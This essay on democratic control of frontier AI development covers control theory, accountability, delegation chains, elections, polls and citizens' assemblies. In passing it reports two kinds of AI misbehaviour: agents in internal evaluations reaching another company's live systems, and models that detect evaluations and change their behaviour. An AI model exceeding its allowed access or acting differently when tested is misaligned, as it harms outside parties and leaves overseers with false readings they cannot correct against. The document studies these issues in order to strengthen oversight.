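# Democratic control of AI development: how governments and company leaders can steer it and answer for it

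## What democratic control of AI development means

Democratic control of AI development means that people who answer to the public can set a direction for the work, notice when it goes wrong, and correct it. Most of the work happens inside a handful of companies called frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly run as agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Elected governments generally neither own these companies nor build the models, so any control the public has must come through laws, agencies, boards and managers.

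The subject became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and several of his rivals agreed at least with the direction. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept the industry leaders' claim that none of them can slow down alone. They then ask which person, inside or outside a company, has the power to refuse, a narrower question than what pace is too fast.

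### Where a model can be steered

A frontier model passes through training, internal use, release and operation, and people decide different things at each stage.

During training, the developer decides how much computing power to use, which data and practice tasks to train on, which behaviour to reward, which tests to run along the way, and what result would make it stop. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and the earlier ones can make it inevitable, even though many look like plain engineering choices. These include which training environments the staff filtered, which evaluations they ran, and which incidents they classed as minor.

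Companies use a model internally before any customer sees it. Staff apply it to the company's own code and research, and evaluators give it tools to test what it can do. Somebody has to decide which networks it can reach and who watches it. These decisions can affect people outside the company, as happened in July 2026, when agents running in OpenAI's internal evaluations reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

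When a developer releases a model, it chooses who gets the model, with what safeguards, and in what form. The developer can still change or withdraw the model if it sells access through its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall the copies.

Once a model is in use, many of the decisions pass to the hospitals, banks and ministries that use it. They choose what an agent may do and who can overrule it. An agent keeps following its instructions after the person who wrote them has changed jobs, and the instructions do not include the purpose that person had in mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found they were running agents that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, so the figure is rough at best.

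Developers have fewer ways to reverse course as an AI system moves from training to release and use. A developer can abandon a training run and lose the money spent on it, or switch off a model running on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights or undo everything an agent has done in someone else's systems.

### The control loop

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organisations, describes control in a way that fits this problem well. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) starts with an outcome that must stay within acceptable limits. Disturbances act on the outcome through an environment and can push it outside those limits. A regulator acts on the same environment to keep the outcome within them. A controller chooses the target that the regulator has to hold. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the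 outcome, whatever the disturbances.

In AI development, the controller is the public acting through its representatives, and the regulator is everyone who works to keep outcomes on target, including agencies, boards and safety staff. The environment is the developer's work and the places where people use its models. A disturbance might be a capability nobody expected or a rival's early release. Ashby insists that the goal must come first and assumes that outside considerations have already fixed it, but in politics setting the goal is the hard part.

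Most regulators cannot detect a disturbance until it affects what they regulate. Ashby's example is a water bath with a thermostat. The thermostat cannot detect someone walking over with a cold flask, only the drop in water temperature that follows. It then compares the temperature with the target, corrects it, and measures again. This repeated cycle of setting a goal, observing, comparing and correcting is the control loop.

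A regulator that works from errors can never be perfect because, as Ashby explains, it gets information about a disturbance only through the outcome. The steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it gets, and if it held the outcome completely constant, it would get none. In practice this often doesn't matter, because small errors give warning of large ones. An animal gets thirsty gradually, for example, so it can turn back towards water before it dies. But this depends on the harm coming in degrees, and when the only states are normal and lethal, there is no small error to give warning.

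Some harms from AI come in degrees. A hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly draws complaints, and correcting it late can still do some good. But to prevent harm from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator has to react to the threat rather than the damage, like Ashby's mouse, which gets to its hole before the cat's claws strike. This works only if the regulator finishes acting before the outcome begins to take shape.

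Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own informed responses allows. For example, a photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. An agency that can only approve or ban a model has two possible responses.

The analogy fails in one respect: companies, unlike water, respond to being measured, by trying to make the number look good. AI models may add to the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. When that happens, the overseer compares the goal with a false reading.

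### What counts as control

Control here means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or reverse it in time. This condenses a longer definition by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also require these people to answer for failing to use that ability. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a halt are useful, but they are not control. By this definition, an outside evaluator who is allowed to see everything but cannot stop anything has no control.

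The same paper separates technical from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. A developer might have a well-tested mechanism for shutting down every copy of a model on its servers, but nobody on duty with the authority to use it. Institutional control also depends on technical control and cannot guarantee it. It would be just as bad if a board ordered a halt and found that the agents were running on machines it did not control.

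Three of the paper's four authors declare that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. That is a reason for caution about their remedies, especially the written record they want for each consequential decision. It seems less of a problem for the definition, which favours no product and is consistent with older theories of accountability.

For control to be democratic, the authority behind it must also be traceable to the people affected, and they must be able to learn the reasons for a decision and replace those who made it.

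### Accountability, and why explaining is not enough

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the common use of the word as praise for almost anything good in government, and an outsider can check whether the definition is met. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to that forum, so a blog post addressed to the general public does not qualify. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a criminal penalty, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation.

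Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a sanction. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from handing over information with no commitment. Nobody has to be punished, and the forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman who finds fault, for example, usually cannot enforce anything but can report to a parliament that can.

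American sentencing shows the difference between transparency and accountability. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges in some states see its score. The news organisation ProPublica documented that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, so the public knew something about its errors. Yet Rost finds no structured forum in which the developer or the courts had to justify those errors, and no single authority over all the places that used the program. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written warnings and limited the score to an advisory role, and some jurisdictions restricted or dropped such tools. If the company had published its secret formula, a defendant with a wrong score would have had a better explanation, but still no way to challenge it except an ordinary appeal.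 The maker of an AI medical device, by contrast, answers to the Food and Drug Administration, which can issue a recall, require a new label or withdraw permission to sell. Rost rates accountability as strained for COMPAS and strong for medical devices. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but their order seems hard to dispute.

Accountability is one form of control, and it mostly applies after the fact. Laws, budgets and direct orders steer conduct beforehand without anyone giving an account. Accountability also affects conduct beforehand, because officials who expect to face questions adjust what they do. But once a model's weights have been published, holding someone to account cannot recall them.

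It can also be hard to identify the actor responsible. Many people shape a decision in a large organisation, and some of them have left by the time it fails. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can get around this by holding the whole organisation liable, or by blaming whoever is at the top. Judging each person on their own contribution is fairer but takes far more investigation. Rosenbacke and colleagues demand a named owner for every consequential decision, which is an attempt to do that investigation in advance.

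### The delegation chain

Representative government works by delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand much of it to ministers, who hand tasks to civil servants and independent bodies. Bovens describes accountability as running back along the same chain, so everyone in the middle both answers for their own conduct and holds others to account. The chain is longer for frontier AI. It runs from voters through the legislature, agency, company board and managers to the AI systems that the managers run.

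Economists and political scientists analyse each link as a principal–agent relationship. The principal gives a task to an agent, which here means a person or organisation, not software. The agent knows more than the principal about how the task is going and may want something different.

Voters know little of what their representative did about AI, and they must judge it along with everything else in a single vote. The representative may care more about investment in the district than about test results. The agency knows its own files better than the legislature does, and may prefer to avoid a fight with a rich company. Having several legislators oversee the agency does not necessarily help. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard models legislators who share one agency. Checking it takes effort from each of them, and what one finds out reaches the others.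 For some levels of effort, the legislators together check less than would serve their joint interest, because each can wait for another to do the checking.

The link from agency to board differs from the others because the state delegated nothing to the board, which gets its power from the developer's owners. The company still knows more than the agency about the model, the test results and the near misses, because the agency sees only what the law lets it demand and what the company volunteers. The company also wants revenue and a lead over its rivals. An agency can act as a forum for the company, as courts do for people who never worked for them, but a statute or a contract has to create the obligation that delegation creates elsewhere in the chain.

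Company executives have a large say in what reaches the board, and they usually have more to gain from going ahead than from waiting. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this holds all along the chain, and that the people who know most may also have the strongest reasons to proceed.

The agent at the last link in the chain is a machine. It may act faster than a manager can read, and training may have produced behaviour that its developers did not intend. It cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense, because it is neither an official nor an organisation that a forum could call to account, so a person one step up must be responsible. Rost argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption holds less well as systems become more capable than the people who check them.

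Losses of information compound along the chain. To illustrate, if each of the five links passed up 90 per cent of what the principal needed to know, voters would receive about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). An independent supervisor can shorten the route, but it is one more agent and depends on the company for access.

### Weak and strong democratic control

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 conference paper, Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives a narrow and a wide answer to how much of AI this chain should cover. He objects that experts and interest groups now settle questions of fairness and safety in standards bodies and professional circles, using methods that shut most people out. Yet AI systems are political, he argues, in two ways that he takes from the theorist Langdon Winner. First, they settle disputes. In Kentucky, an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud displaced the judgement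 of social workers, which did not return when the state withdrew the program. Second, they suit particular economic and political orders. Training a large language model takes so much computing power that it fits a market with a few big firms.

"Weak" control covers only the state's own use of AI. It has three requirements. Citizens must know which systems the government runs, for what purpose and on what data. The government may use a system only under a specific law passed by an elected legislature, rather than simply buying it as it would word-processing software. And an authority separate from the executive must supervise that use, an idea he develops from Sun Yat-sen's proposal for a distinct control power. His reasons are that governments have a long record of watching citizens outside the law, and that officials can easily present a political choice, such as which families count as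 risky, as a technical one. "Weak" describes only the scope of this control, not how strict it is. Even the public registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam, among the best examples when he wrote, lacked basic accuracy figures for many systems.

"Strong" control extends to private AI and gives a say to the people a system affects. The argument for it is based on freedom. People develop themselves through shared activities, so as equals they should help make decisions about activities they join or are affected by. Technology is a means, and the people who live with it should have a say over its purposes. On this view, accountability alone is not enough, because it comes too late for people already harmed and because some harms, such as a change in the nature of work, are no single decision-maker's fault.

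He distinguishes five things one might control: the operation of a technology, where and how people use it in a given workplace, its design, its permitted uses, and what anyone may produce at all. He does not want citizens to vote on everything. Strong control would mostly cover permitted uses, with some say in workplaces. He largely gives up on controlling production, except for things like autonomous weapons, because many kinds of model require only coding skill, a laptop and an internet connection. Frontier models are an exception, as his own remark about computing power implies. A few companies with enormous data centres are much easier to supervise than thousands of programmers, so the law can probably regulate the training of frontier models, which his version of strong control would mostly leave alone.

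He also concedes that states are unlikely to give votes to non-citizens. A person in Nairobi may be affected by a model trained in California but have no say in Californian or American law. International forums might put some pressure on states, but he does not expect them to bind anyone. So even strong control, as far as it is achievable, draws its authority from only some of the people affected.

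### Three objections

Some critics fear that public control would stifle innovation and slow growth. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that control does not require the public to take part in every technical decision, and that states have combined technical progress with human flourishing before. The first point usefully narrows the objection, but the second is weak because he gives no example and does not estimate what would be lost through delay. He also does not address the speed of AI development. Ter-Minassian (2025), who favours a mix of expertise and participation, sets out the opposing case fairly in *Democratizing AI Governance*: development outpaces democratic decision-making, and some high-stakes decisions need an immediate answer from people who understand them.

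He has a better answer to those who doubt that the public knows enough. Citizens can decide what values a system should serve and which risks are acceptable without having to pick accuracy metrics. They would have a staff of experts from several disciplines and could question rival experts. There is some evidence that this works. In France, 150 citizens drawn by lot met over seven sessions from 2019 to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and they produced 149 proposals. But some participants felt that the experts were steering them, and Ter-Minassian records that the government weakened several key proposals in its 2021 law. So the French case supports the claim that ordinary people can do the work, but not his further condition that the result must be binding. He also admits that unwillingness to take part is harder to overcome than ignorance.

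The third objection appeals to property rights. For the philosopher Robert Nozick, the legitimate state is a nightwatchman that enforces rights and does little else, so a company's model would be its own affair. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that no AI company can claim its systems as the product of its labour alone. Many people produce them jointly, they often contain open-source software, they often derive from publicly funded research, and some developers trained them on data acquired unjustly. These points weaken the claim to absolute ownership, but they would support a tax, or payment to those who supplied the data, at least as well as a power to halt a training run. Many of them also apply to any modern product. A better reply starts from Nozick's own view that the state should protect people from harm by others, which includes harm from a model that endangers bystanders. That would justify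 stopping dangerous projects, but not giving the public a say over what AI is for.

### Five conditions for judging an arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their proposals with theories of delegation, accountability, regulation, reliable organisations and cybernetics. Principal–agent theory explains why those in charge may lack information and why independent supervision is one response, while cybernetics explains why information has to arrive early enough for a correction to work. The theories yield five conditions only when combined: authority, information, independence, accountability and time. Each condition suggests something to check, and each has a typical way of failing while everything looks in order.

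| Condition | What to check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which named person can stop or change the work, and at which stage | The power exists on paper, with triggers so narrow that they never apply |
| Information | Whether that person sees test results, incidents and internal dissent | Exceptions to access grow until they cover the parts that matter |
| Independence | Who pays the overseer and who can dismiss them | The overseer relies on the developer for income |
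| Accountability | Who can question the decision, and what can follow | The explanation changes nothing |
| Time | Whether checking ends before the next step that nobody can undo | The review concerns a model that the company has already replaced |

Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A supervisor with full authority but no information can only guess, and the other conditions are worthless once it is too late to change course. The papers acknowledge that none of these theories shows that the proposed measures would work. The conditions are more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for proving it sound.

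They also leave out democracy, since a competent inspectorate under a dictatorship could meet all five. Bovens tests for it by asking how far an arrangement lets bodies with a democratic mandate monitor conduct, evaluate it, and get those responsible to change it. One therefore has to ask where authority came from and to whom those who hold it are accountable. A safety officer who answers only to a company's founders may halt a dangerous training run in time without voters having any part in the decision.

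## How citizens and elected bodies set the goals

Steering AI development requires someone to decide how fast to go, which risks to accept, and what the systems are for. At present, company executives make most of these choices. The public can influence them through elections and the laws that follow, ballot measures, citizens' assemblies, and consultations run by the companies. Whether the public should make choices on such a technical subject at all is an older question that needs to be addressed first.

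### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl took up that question in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and summarized his answer in a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He argues against guardianship, rule by a small group who know what the public good requires and have the virtue to pursue it. Plato proposed guardianship, Confucius held a similar view, and Lenin's vanguard party was a later version.

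Dahl states the case for guardians fairly. Few policies are as complex as those on nuclear weapons, and none could affect so many people so badly. The experts in charge need only be good enough by human standards, and if the present ones fall short, a country can find and train better ones. Brutal regimes have abused the argument, but he doesn't think this refutes it, because democratic ideas have been abused too. The case carries over easily to AI, since few voters could interpret a test of a frontier model and some mistakes would be permanent.

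Dahl first replies that nuclear policy involves moral questions, such as how much risk of war deterrence justifies, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. People cannot answer these questions just by knowing about missiles, and Dahl sees no reason to think that the few people who set nuclear policy are unusually good at answering them. Their training may even dull their moral sense.

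He also doubts that technical knowledge qualifies anyone to rule. Specialists know one field and are necessarily ignorant of others. If members of some discipline claim to combine moral and technical understanding, he suggests that they state their policies in a dozen areas and have experts in each area examine the answers. Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world tends to work, and common sense sometimes supplies better ones. For example, when the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted trouble. The Soviet Union did the same, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads.

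In his most original argument, Dahl concludes that the advantage of experts shrinks until it disappears when a decision combines uncertainty with a trade-off between values. He draws on a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a flu epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save 200. Most people chose the first programme when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but the second when the same options were described in terms of deaths. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl's conclusion goes a little too far, because someone who has tested a model for months can estimate the chance that it breaks out of its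 test environment better than a voter can. But he seems right that experts have no advantage in judging how large a chance is acceptable.

Voters who delegate authority can take it back, but people ruled by guardians can do so only by revolting. Authoritarian regimes have found no satisfactory way to select guardians, train them or remove the bad ones, and their rulers act on information that subordinates have distorted.

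Dahl's argument is against permanent rule by experts, which few people openly propose for AI. It doesn't count against ordinary expert agencies, because a legislature can abolish them. It has more force against the present arrangement, where company executives decide matters that voters never delegated to them. The argument is weakest in claiming that democracies learn from their mistakes, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills them. Dahl could answer that guardians make fatal mistakes too, and he does say leaders of undemocratic regimes committed the worst blunders of the twentieth century.

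In a 1953 essay quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. Much later, Van Buuren similarly concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that different ideas of nuclear strategy change how far the weapons conflict with democracy, but none makes the two sufficiently compatible. Biology offers better examples of laypeople helping to govern a frightening technology.

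### Two precedents from biology

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some of its biologists objected that an altered microbe might escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and in July asked for a three-month halt to the experiments that needed the stricter levels of containment. It later extended the halt to about seven months in all, during which less hazardous work continued.

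The city appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a heating-oil dealer who had been mayor, a nun with a nursing background, a structural engineer, a physician and a university teacher of science policy. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with more monitoring, community representation on the universities' safety committees, and a biohazards committee for the city. The board's report was not binding, but the council turned most of it into an ordinance that February.

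The Cambridge case is good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute and that they do not simply ban what frightens them. The seven-month halt did not prevent the city from later becoming a centre of the biotechnology industry. The case is weaker evidence that such a board would catch a real danger, because the feared epidemics never came and a board that approved everything would have seemed just as competent. The council also had leverage that no city has over a frontier AI developer, because Harvard could not easily move, while an AI company can train its next model in another state.

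Britain moved more slowly. Four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the government appointed a committee of sixteen, including doctors, scientists, lawyers and a theologian, to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it. The committee's 1984 report recommended allowing research on human embryos only under licence and for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around the fifteenth day a structure called the primitive streak appears, and after that an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so one can argue that an individual's development begins then. Three members rejected all embryo research. Warnock accepted that others could defend a different day, but she thought the law needed a fixed limit that anyone could check by counting days.

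The report was only advice, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament adopted the 14-day rule in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made breaking it a crime and created an authority to license clinics and laboratories. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and requires them to be fewer than half of its other members.

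Each participant in the British case did a job it was suited to. Biologists described what happens in the second week, a mixed committee proposed a limit, elected members debated it and voted, and a body with a lay majority applied it. The limit hardly restricted research for a quarter of a century, because researchers could not keep embryos alive in culture for that long. Two laboratories first got close to it in 2016. A limit on frontier models would probably cost companies money from the first day, and there is no agreed point in a training run equivalent to the primitive streak.

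### What the 2026 elections said about AI

In both cases an elected body made the outcome binding. The same is broadly true of the channels through which public preferences could now reach AI development:

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election and statute | One vote for a candidate, covering every issue at once | A legislature, and possibly a law | Everyone in the jurisdiction, if the law passes |
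| Ballot measure | A yes or no to a fixed text | A rule, usually local | Anyone who builds or operates there |
| Citizens' assembly | Days or months of argument among people drawn by lot | Recommendations | Nobody, unless an authority or a referendum adopts them |
| Company consultation | Votes, comments or interviews, often from users | A report, sometimes an experimental model | Nobody |

American voters used the first two channels in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races, while well-funded groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn spending into victories. CBS News, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), described an exit poll in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor and large majorities opposed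 having one built in their community.

An election result cannot show that voters gave Congress a mandate to restrain AI. It shows who won, but not which of the winner's policies the voters wanted, or whether they wanted any of them. Dahl was sceptical of mandate claims in general. His lecture section "The Myth of the Mandate" starts from election night in 1980, when the incoming vice-president told the country what Ronald Reagan's victory meant.

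The exit poll supports his claim. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre near them, yet they voted mainly for Republican candidates, so nobody could have learned their view of data centres from their ballots. In a second analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Donald Trump and stressed the cost of living, along with tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the reasons for the swing. This is his own estimate, but he wants strong AI laws, so he had no obvious reason to understate AI's role.

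Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of attitudes to AI. Earlier CBS News polling found that worries about the environment and local resources drove the opposition, and a person can have those worries without having a view on how fast models should improve. The two attitudes are related, though. Most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres nearby. Candidates seem to have learned that they could campaign against the industry without being punished for it, which may change what legislators are willing to do even though voters gave them no specific instructions.

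Even if voters clearly wanted an AI law, the Congress they elected might not have enough votes to pass one. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

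Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because people vote on a text. Measures to restrict data centres won in the great majority of places that voted on them. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules and requirements for approval. The institute opposes a national ban on data centres, so it has a reason to play down the results, but both observations are easy to check. These votes bind builders only in the places concerned, so a developer can build elsewhere. They also don't set rules for what a model may do or how a company must test it.

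### What people tell pollsters

Polls can measure public opinion on AI directly, but their results are not binding. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Wiblin, who does not name his pollsters, reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly.

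The wording matters in each case. Quinnipiac's question mentions a delay, which makes 86 per cent more impressive than it would be for a question about safety alone. But it doesn't say how long the delay would be, and respondents who would accept a month may not accept five years. The Journal's pause covers both software development and building work, so someone who objects only to the building work might also say yes. It is also odd that more people wanted a pause than wanted immediate federal regulation, since probably only the federal government could impose a nationwide pause.

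Distrust may explain part of this. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) finds that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue regulation, but that there is little agreement on what should come first or who should do it. One survey he cites found more trust in independent experts than in either the federal government or industry. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) treats polls as broad indicators that cannot settle which kind of regulation or regulator to choose. Polls do seem good enough to rule out some claims. With 67 per cent against 2, a politician has very little evidence for saying that the public wants faster development.

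### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn and argue. Organisers draw members by lot, adjust the group to resemble the population, and bring in experts. Dahl came to favour a similar body, and in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he imagined a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would deliberate on one issue for perhaps a year. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to *AI governance*, a page by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies.

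In 2024, Taiwan used the method to address fraudsters' use of deepfakes in online advertisements. The government did not want to impose censorship from above. Tang, then the digital minister, describes how officials texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to match the population. They deliberated in tables of ten, with AI serving only as facilitator, and participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. Legislators passed an anti-fraud law that year, and that law, rather than the participants' ideas, bound the platforms.

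*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give a citizens' panel leverage over developers without passing a law on each question. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Laboratories, research organisations and any group with 100,000 signatures could submit one. A developer could decline to adopt any of the three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that require one. This would put real pressure on a developer as long as federal business matters to it. The proposal would govern how a finished model behaves, but not the pace of development.

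A hundred people are also a small sample. If the population were evenly split on a question, a random group of 100 would typically come within about 10 percentage points of that split, compared with about 5 points for Taiwan's 447 and 3 for Dahl's thousand. A vote of 55 to 45 in Frazier's council could easily have gone the other way if different members had been drawn. Matching members by age or region reduces the error somewhat but doesn't correct for differences in willingness to serve, and people who answer an official text message about AI probably differ from those who delete it.

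*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests two tasks that suit a slow body like a citizens' assembly. The assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there will be no time to deliberate, and it could judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks seem more promising than asking 100 people whether a particular model is ready.

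The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that scholars concentrate too much on random selection and deliberation and should instead study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Parties, unions and campaigns remain after the vote and can punish a government that ignores them, whereas an assembly normally disbands. The French climate proposals, which the government later weakened, fit this criticism rather well.

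### Consultations run by companies

The best-documented case of public input changing a model is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool where people submit statements and vote on each other's. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped voters with similar opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups. They turned these into a constitution, then trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

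Roughly half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models guided by the two constitutions performed about equally on language and mathematics, and the one guided by the public version showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as legitimise it. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and from tests the company chose.

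Little followed from the experiment. Anthropic cited it in 2024 when adding a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used its products and what they hoped for. But Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. She was also an adviser to OpenAI's 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of consulting the public. She says the programme fell far short of what the company's reach would have allowed. Meta assembled nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each.

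None of the exercises Landemore describes obliged a company to do anything, though she campaigns for more consultation and so has an interest in calling these efforts unfinished. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning, drawn from government projects under Barack Obama and in Singapore, that people can take part on online platforms without influencing decisions unless an institution commits to act. A company could, for example, promise to adopt any principle with 80 per cent support or publish its reasons for refusing, but it could later cancel that promise.

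### Landemore's global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, first set out a public plan with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), a September essay written with Tang, applies the idea to the question Amodei had just raised. Landemore wants a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast frontier models improve. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

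Landemore's argument comes from game theory. Laboratories fear losing to one another, governments in Washington and Beijing fear the same, and each race serves as an excuse for the other. She thinks this is a stag hunt rather than, as many people believe, a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever rivals do. In a stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who leaves gets a hare and ruins the hunt for the rest. Nobody prefers the hare, but each hunter may take it for fear that somebody else will.

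Suppose, for illustration, that a safe, shared slowdown is worth 4 to a developer, racing is worth 3 whatever others do, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the others slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so a developer should do it when *p* is above three-quarters. Developers would then slow down without being forced if they were confident enough in one another, which is why Landemore asks for verification and for a witness whom all parties believe. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would supply some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so in her view a rival government has little reason to trust them.

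The argument fails if racing while others slow down is worth 5 instead of 3 and racing against other racers is still worth 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the others do, and no witness can help. Austin quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission who said in September that America needs to win the race "absolutely". Someone who believes that and doubts the danger would race even if sure that others would slow down. Whether the game is a stag hunt therefore depends on what governments believe about the risk. An assembly might influence those beliefs but could not take them for granted.

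It is also unclear why a group of ordinary citizens would make a good witness to technical facts, since they could not check a training run themselves and would have to trust inspectors. They could more credibly say what pace of AI development people around the world would accept. That is a judgement about values, and Dahl thought experts had no special qualification to make such judgements.

In the August essay, Landemore proposed reaching a global assembly in three stages, because she feared there would be no time to start with the best version. Companies would first use their own chatbots, each with hundreds of millions of users or more, to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. They could have a draft within months. Next, people would deliberate with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible,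 would send their results to a global assembly convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would bind through reputation and gradual influence, with no court to enforce it. Landemore acknowledges that many states violate the declaration daily. She adds that states refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips, though somebody would have to control those supplies and agree to withhold them.

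### Unstable opinions and framed questions

Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a deliberative poll, which measures opinions before and after people learn about a subject and discuss it. Participants considered using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They were, on the whole, more supportive after learning about the cases. Opinions on frontier models could shift the same way, or they could shift the opposite way, since people who learn more about the July attack on Hugging Face may become more worried. Either way, a legislature that wrote today's poll figures into law might be enacting opinions that people would change after a few hours of discussion.

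This is a reason not to treat a poll as an instruction. It is a weaker argument against public control itself, because in Dahl's flu example sophisticated people reverse themselves too. General aims are probably also steadier than opinions on particular measures, so people may still want safety rules after an argument changes their mind about a pause.

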